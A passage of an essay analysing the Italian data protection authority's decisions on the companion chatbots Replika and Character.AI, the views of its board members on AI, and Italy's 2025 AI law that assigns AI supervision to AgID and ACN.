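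Adults can also object that the choice is theirs. The 2025 decision mostly respects this, since it leaves them free to use Replika as a romantic partner. The 2023 stop did not respect it, because a measure meant to protect children led Luka to cut off every adult in Italy, including any who had come to rely on the chatbot for comfort. If companion chatbots create dependence, a sudden stop is especially hard on the people the regulator worries about most. The Garante could have closed registration at once and ordered a short notice period for existing adult users. The stop probably also affected users outside Italy, because Luka told the Garante that it had withdrawn sexual conversations from all new users.

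Age checks also intrude on users' privacy. To exclude children, a service has to check everyone, and few people would want a copy of their passport stored beside their conversations with a virtual lover. Analysing chats for signs of a child avoids the need for a passport, but software then examines every adult's intimate messages. The best answer is for an outside service to confirm only that a user is over 18, without learning which site she is visiting. A digital identity wallet could do this. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary of its annual report, records that the authority advised on Italy's wallet, though not specifically for chatbots.

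### The court challenge and the inquiry into training

Luka has challenged the fine in court. The case is pending, according to notes on the decision and the press release, and no ruling appears to be public. The published decision omits the passages that set the fine, so outsiders cannot see how the board arrived at €5 million.

Luka told the Garante in 2023 that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead regulator under the one-stop shop. The board rejected this because Luka had not named the Dutch company or supplied any documents, and Luka's terms mentioned only Delaware and San Francisco. The Court of Rome's OpenAI judgment has made the point more important, but the judgment should not help Luka much unless it has better proof than the general description of Dutch staff it gave the Garante.

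The board also left for a separate inquiry whether Luka had a valid legal basis for developing and training its model. The Garante asked Luka which kinds of data it used, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had made the data anonymous. Luka had already explained part of the process. It said it collected users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "offensive", with short snippets of the surrounding conversation. It then removed names and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets and used them to improve the model. Luka concluded that it did not train on personal data.

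That conclusion is doubtful. Luka had to process personal data to produce the cleaned snippets, which is presumably why it claimed legitimate interest as its legal basis for developing the model. A snippet about a rare illness or an affair in a small town might also identify someone without naming them. The Garante does not appear to have announced a result.

### The Character.AI fine

The board dealt with another companion service, Character.AI, after Scorza left. The service lets users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. A mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that one of its characters had drawn him into an emotionally abusive relationship.

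The Garante opened its investigation on 7 November 2024, when Scorza was still a member, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened investigation into Character Technologies*. The remaining board fined Character Technologies €158,000 on 3 July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the Garante found faults in the privacy notice, the safeguards for minors and the age checks, and that the company was late in preparing an impact assessment and appointing an EU representative.

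| | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Board members in office at the decision | Four | Three |
| Minors allowed by the company | No | Yes |
| Breach of the rule on legal basis | Yes | None listed |
| Breach over the impact assessment | None found | Yes |
| Fine | €5 million | €158,000 |

The Replika fine was more than thirty times larger. The breaches differ, and a fine also depends on the company's turnover and conduct, so the gap does not show that the board became more lenient without Scorza. The list of breached articles in Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* does not include the rule on legal basis, which was central to the Replika case. The board ordered corrective measures alongside the smaller fine.

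The finding on the impact assessment may matter more than the amount. The assessment requires a company to consider risks to people's rights and freedoms beforehand, and for a chatbot that plays characters for teenagers, these plausibly include emotional dependence. The Garante can then ask what the company did about a risk it had identified itself. This duty to assess and reduce risk does not forbid a chatbot from acting as a child's friend.

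The three remaining members also addressed emotion detection at work. Orlando and Zampone list a warning that the Garante issued on 14 May 2026 to Myndoor, an Italian start-up whose add-on for the messaging services Slack and Teams analyses workers' chats to detect emotions and stress. Workers choose whether to use the add-on, which gives them personalised suggestions, but the Garante still warned Myndoor of a possible breach.

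## Stanzione, Cerrina Feroni and Ghiglia on who should govern AI

AI has featured prominently in all four of Stanzione's annual speeches to Parliament since 2023. He often quotes philosophers and poets and seldom spends more than a few sentences on any one product, so the speeches are a better guide to his principles than to how he would decide a case. He used those principles to argue that the Garante should supervise AI in Italy, but Parliament gave most of that role to two government agencies.

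### Opaque systems and transparent people

Stanzione (2023), in *Il potere dell'innovazione e la solitudine digitale*, described data protection law as a way to redistribute power over information. In his account, privacy began as a middle-class right to be left alone. He wanted it to protect everyone, especially those with the least power against companies and public bodies that know a great deal about them.

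Stanzione's main fear was that people would become ever more transparent to technologies that were themselves becoming ever more opaque. One of his examples was SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud. If such a system flagged a housing benefit claimant because of her neighbourhood, the benefits authority could see her records, but she could not see why it suspected her. The GDPR entitles her to meaningful information about how an automated decision works and, in most cases, to have a human review it. Without that information, she would find it very hard to show that the system discriminated against her. In this practical sense, Stanzione treats data protection as a precondition of other rights.

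Stanzione took the idea furthest when he discussed brain-reading. Researchers had combined brain scans with language models to decode some of a person's thoughts, and he welcomed this work because it might help paralysed patients. But *Regolare il futuro* (Stanzione, 2024) called the privacy of thought a precondition of freedom of conscience. This is probably his most convincing argument, since few people would think freely if others could read their thoughts, though it concerns a very different problem from those the Garante usually handles.

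In 2024 he also compared autonomous weapons to the atomic bomb and spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment". Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act applies to military systems, so he has no powers over them.

### How his message changed

In 2023 Stanzione was confident that regulation and innovation were compatible. He praised European law for regulating the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself, and cited the ChatGPT case as proof that dialogue with the Garante could steer innovation without blocking it. Scorza was less sure by late 2024, when he thought none of the available legal bases fitted AI training well.

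Scorza and Stanzione also gave different reasons for distrusting data from the web. Scorza was mostly concerned that people had never agreed to its use. Stanzione told Parliament in 2024 that much of this data is wrong. He was discussing plans to profile taxpayers with information scraped from websites, and warned that errors would spread through every later step of the algorithm's decision.

Stanzione and Scorza sound further apart on the economic value of privacy than they are. Stanzione said in 2023 that the law should not reduce personal data to a resource for companies to exploit. He worried that news websites that make readers either accept tracking or pay could turn privacy into a luxury. Scorza had called privacy rights commercial assets, but he was not proposing that people sell them.

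In 2025 Stanzione said that the platforms' "otherwise unlimited private power" needed to be regulated, Carli and Gagliardi report in *Privacy watchdog*. If the law did not do this, he said, the platforms would end up defining people's freedoms and how democracy works.

Stanzione, the Garante's president, opened his 2023 speech with the contest between the United States and China over chips. By July 2026 he was calling AI itself the "new infrastructure of power" and the main ground of competition between states. He argued that democracies are at a disadvantage in information warfare because they cannot allow algorithms to manipulate information without betraying themselves. The argument is risky for a regulator to use, though, because a government that accepts it might well loosen the rules so that its own companies can catch up.

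### Work and children

Stanzione's comments on work became more specific over time. In 2023 he said employees have a right to know the main parameters of automated systems that assess them, and warned of a "digital neo-Taylorism", a reference to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory work into timed steps. In 2024 he turned to the whole labour market and cited estimates that AI could replace about 85 million jobs and create 97 million. He added that the change could still increase inequality, a fair concern because the people who lose the old jobs may not be the ones who get the new ones. In 2026 he asked for a specific change to the law on automated decisions about workers.

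He has consistently preferred age checks and education to keeping children offline. In 2023 he said the aim was to make social networks safer, not to prohibit them. He suggested that trusted third parties could check ages without compiling a file on every child. In 2024 he called digital education far more necessary than bans.

He sounded more worried in 2025, when he spoke of "intolerable dangers" from AI, especially for minors, and wanted the utmost rigour on age checks and an alliance between institutions and educators. L'Indipendente's *Sempre più adolescenti puntano ai rapporti parasociali con l'IA* (2025) reports that he also pointed to the growing number of young people who form one-sided emotional bonds with commercial chatbots. In 2023 he had used the phrase "digital solitude" for a child who meets unsuitable content online with no adult nearby. A companion chatbot raises a slightly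 different problem, because the child may turn to it to feel less alone.

### The deepfake warning

A deepfake is a realistic but fake image, video or recording of a real person. Stanzione said in 2024 that deepfakes allow anyone to be imitated and lead people to undervalue what is unique about each person. In 2025 the Garante received several reports about deepfakes, opened an investigation, and found many services that could make them from someone's voice or pictures.

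The board then issued a formal warning to users of these services that making and sharing such material without the consent of the person shown can seriously violate that person's rights and may also be a crime. The Garante's summary of its work in 2025 names Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff as examples of these services. The Garante also told the providers to design their services to comply with data protection law from the start.

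The board went further against Clothoff, an app that turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes, by imposing a provisional limitation on the British Virgin Islands company behind it. An offshore company that sells fake nudes has much less reason to cooperate than OpenAI had in 2023.

The warning also has limits, because a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate is unlikely to have read it. But it makes clear that he can break data protection law himself, whatever the provider has done, and it may help a school or parent explain this to him.

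Sexual abuse involving images is a large part of the Garante's work, though its figures do not measure deepfakes. The Garante received 823 reports about the spread or threatened spread of intimate material in 2024 and 854 in 2025. The most common type in 2025 was sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate pictures unless the victim pays or sends more. The Garante also sent prosecutors 65 reports of possible crimes that year, up from 16, and 54 of the 65 concerned sexual images or videos spread without consent.

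### Who supervises AI in Italy

Each EU country chooses the authorities that will enforce much of the AI Act. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that check high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority can inspect systems already on the market, investigate incidents and impose fines.

In his 2024 speech, Stanzione said the Garante would be the most coherent choice to supervise AI. He argued that the supervisor should be independent because AI affects fundamental rights in almost every field. He cited the philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who held that majority rule has limits where rights to liberty are at stake. For example, an elected majority can decide how much to spend on AI in hospitals, but it should not be able to deny some patients the right to an explanation.

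He also cited the Garante's interventions over ChatGPT, Replika and OpenAI's video generator Sora. It had been able to act because the GDPR already covered the use of personal data to train algorithms and make automated decisions, and the AI Act would not change that.

Law 132/2025, Italy's AI law of September 2025, gave the main roles to two agencies that answer to the government. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) became the notifying authority. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) became the market surveillance authority and Italy's contact point with the EU institutions. Both must also promote AI. The law preserves the Garante's existing powers, so the GDPR still applies to AI.

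The government then drafted a decree to fill in the details, and Parliament was examining it in July 2026. Under the draft, the Bank of Italy and the regulators for financial markets and insurance would supervise high-risk AI in banking and credit. The Garante would supervise high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes such as elections.

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. ACN would check whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements, while the Garante could check whether the employer had told applicants about it and had a legal basis for using their data. If a police force used a high-risk system, the Garante would make both checks. If the system were not high-risk, ACN and the Garante would have to cooperate. The division is workable, but a company or public office might struggle to know which authority to contact.

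### What Stanzione asked for

All four members, including Scorza, took part in the board's first opinion on the AI bill, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024). In May 2025, when the Senate had passed the bill and the Chamber was considering it, Stanzione told a hearing that legislators had not taken up the Garante's comments. By then he was asking for a secure place beside AgID and ACN, less than he had claimed in his 2024 speech. The draft decree later met some of his requests.

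| Stanzione's request in May 2025 | The draft decree in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Name the Garante as supervisor of high-risk AI in policing, borders, justice and democracy | Did so |
| Give it a seat on the committee that coordinates the AI authorities | Included a clause protecting its powers |
| Make AgID and ACN share files that raise data protection issues | Required them to coordinate with the Garante and share relevant information where necessary |
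| Involve it in the official testing space for new AI systems | Did not mention it |
| Protect job applicants as well as employees | Required a human to take the final decision on hiring |

A seat on the committee is more useful to the Garante than a clause protecting its powers. The clause lets the Garante object if the committee oversteps, but a member can influence plans before they are settled.

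The bill set rules on when minors could consent to AI's use of their data, and Stanzione also wanted it to require proper age checks. The bill required researchers developing AI for healthcare to notify the Garante of certain uses of patients' data, and gave the Garante 30 days to block them. Stanzione feared that researchers would take the Garante's silence for approval, so he wanted the law to state that it could still investigate and punish them after the 30 days.

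On 14 July 2026 the board gave a favourable opinion on the draft decree, with Stanzione as rapporteur. The Garante's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) attached four conditions, among them that the decree should let the Garante issue guidelines in its own sectors, as the other authorities could in theirs. The decree should also refer to the Garante's existing procedure for fines, including the rule on where the money goes. It should involve the Garante in the testing space whenever a project uses personal data, which the board said the AI Act requires.

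The fourth condition concerned liability for wrongly approving an AI system. The Garante would have to carry out the official check on some systems before use, as well as supervise them afterwards. The AI Act lets a country either take direct responsibility for mistakes in these checks or have the checking body buy insurance, and the draft did not specify which Italy would do. At his hearing on the decree, Stanzione said he preferred the state to take responsibility. The government could accept all four conditions without changing who supervises most AI.

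The draft decree would stop employers from letting software alone decide whether to hire or dismiss someone, or to change the terms of her job. The board also suggested that the ban could cover assessments of workers. This seems sensible, because a warehouse worker with a low automated score might lose a promotion long before her employer considers dismissing her.

### The case for the government's choice

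The AI Act is largely a product safety law, so its supervisor has to judge whether a developer has tested a system properly, documented it and secured it against attack. A cybersecurity agency is a more natural choice than a privacy authority to supervise software that controls a water network and uses almost no personal data. The Garante can still act under the GDPR when a system uses personal data.

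Stanzione's account of the Garante's resources also counts against giving it the wider role. He told the July 2026 hearing that the gap between its small staff and its duties was "dramatic" and growing. Without more money from Parliament, the Garante would have struggled to oversee most of the AI market as well. The draft decree provides no new money for anyone, and he warned that this could weaken the whole system.

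He still regretted the decision, saying at the same hearing that making the Garante the general supervisor would have simplified matters and reduced administrative burdens. He has a point where AI uses personal data, as in the hiring example, because the employer would have dealt with one authority, but the developer of the water software would have gained little.

His argument about independence is harder to answer. It is strongest where the state uses AI on its own citizens, and the draft already has the Garante supervise AI used in policing, border control and the courts. But public bodies also use AI to decide who gets benefits. ACN would probably supervise a system like SyRI, which would put an agency under the prime minister in charge of checking other parts of the government. ACN might do this well, but it would have less protection than the Garante if a minister disliked its findings.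 It would also have to police a technology that it is legally required to promote.

The Garante's own independence is open to question, because parties share out the board's seats and its members are under criminal investigation. These problems are a reason to reform how Parliament chooses the board, but they do not make a government agency more independent.

### Cerrina Feroni and Ghiglia

*Intelligenza artificiale e ruolo della protezione dei dati personali* (Cerrina Feroni, 2023) appeared on 14 February, twelve days after the order against Replika and before the one against ChatGPT. In it, Cerrina Feroni called the relationship between AI and personal data protection an enormous subject, with technical, legal and ethical sides. She presented AI as an anthropological and philosophical challenge as well as one of infrastructure, and quoted a description of it as "a means, but also a world".

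This is close to the view of Stanzione, who told Parliament in 2024 that AI would have effects that were "anthropological" in a broad sense and that people might not fully grasp. Scorza's comments on ChatGPT start with the more practical questions of what the company told people and whether it had a legal basis. The difference may be mostly one of style, since Cerrina Feroni had to present those same questions to the board as rapporteur on OpenAI's fine.

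Ghiglia, who has written about digital education, went with Stanzione to the June 2026 meeting of the G7 countries' privacy authorities in Paris, according to Italpress' *G7 Privacy a Parigi, principi comuni su tutela dei minori* (2026). The meeting produced common principles on protecting minors and on digital technologies. Ghiglia and Cerrina Feroni both took part in the board's opinions on the AI bill and the draft decree. Neither opinion sets out the members' individual views, so it is unclear from them whether Ghiglia or Cerrina Feroni shares Stanzione's regret about the general role. Ghiglia is the member with roots in the party of Meloni, whose government chose AgID and ACN, but he took part in an opinion asking her government to give the Garante more powers.
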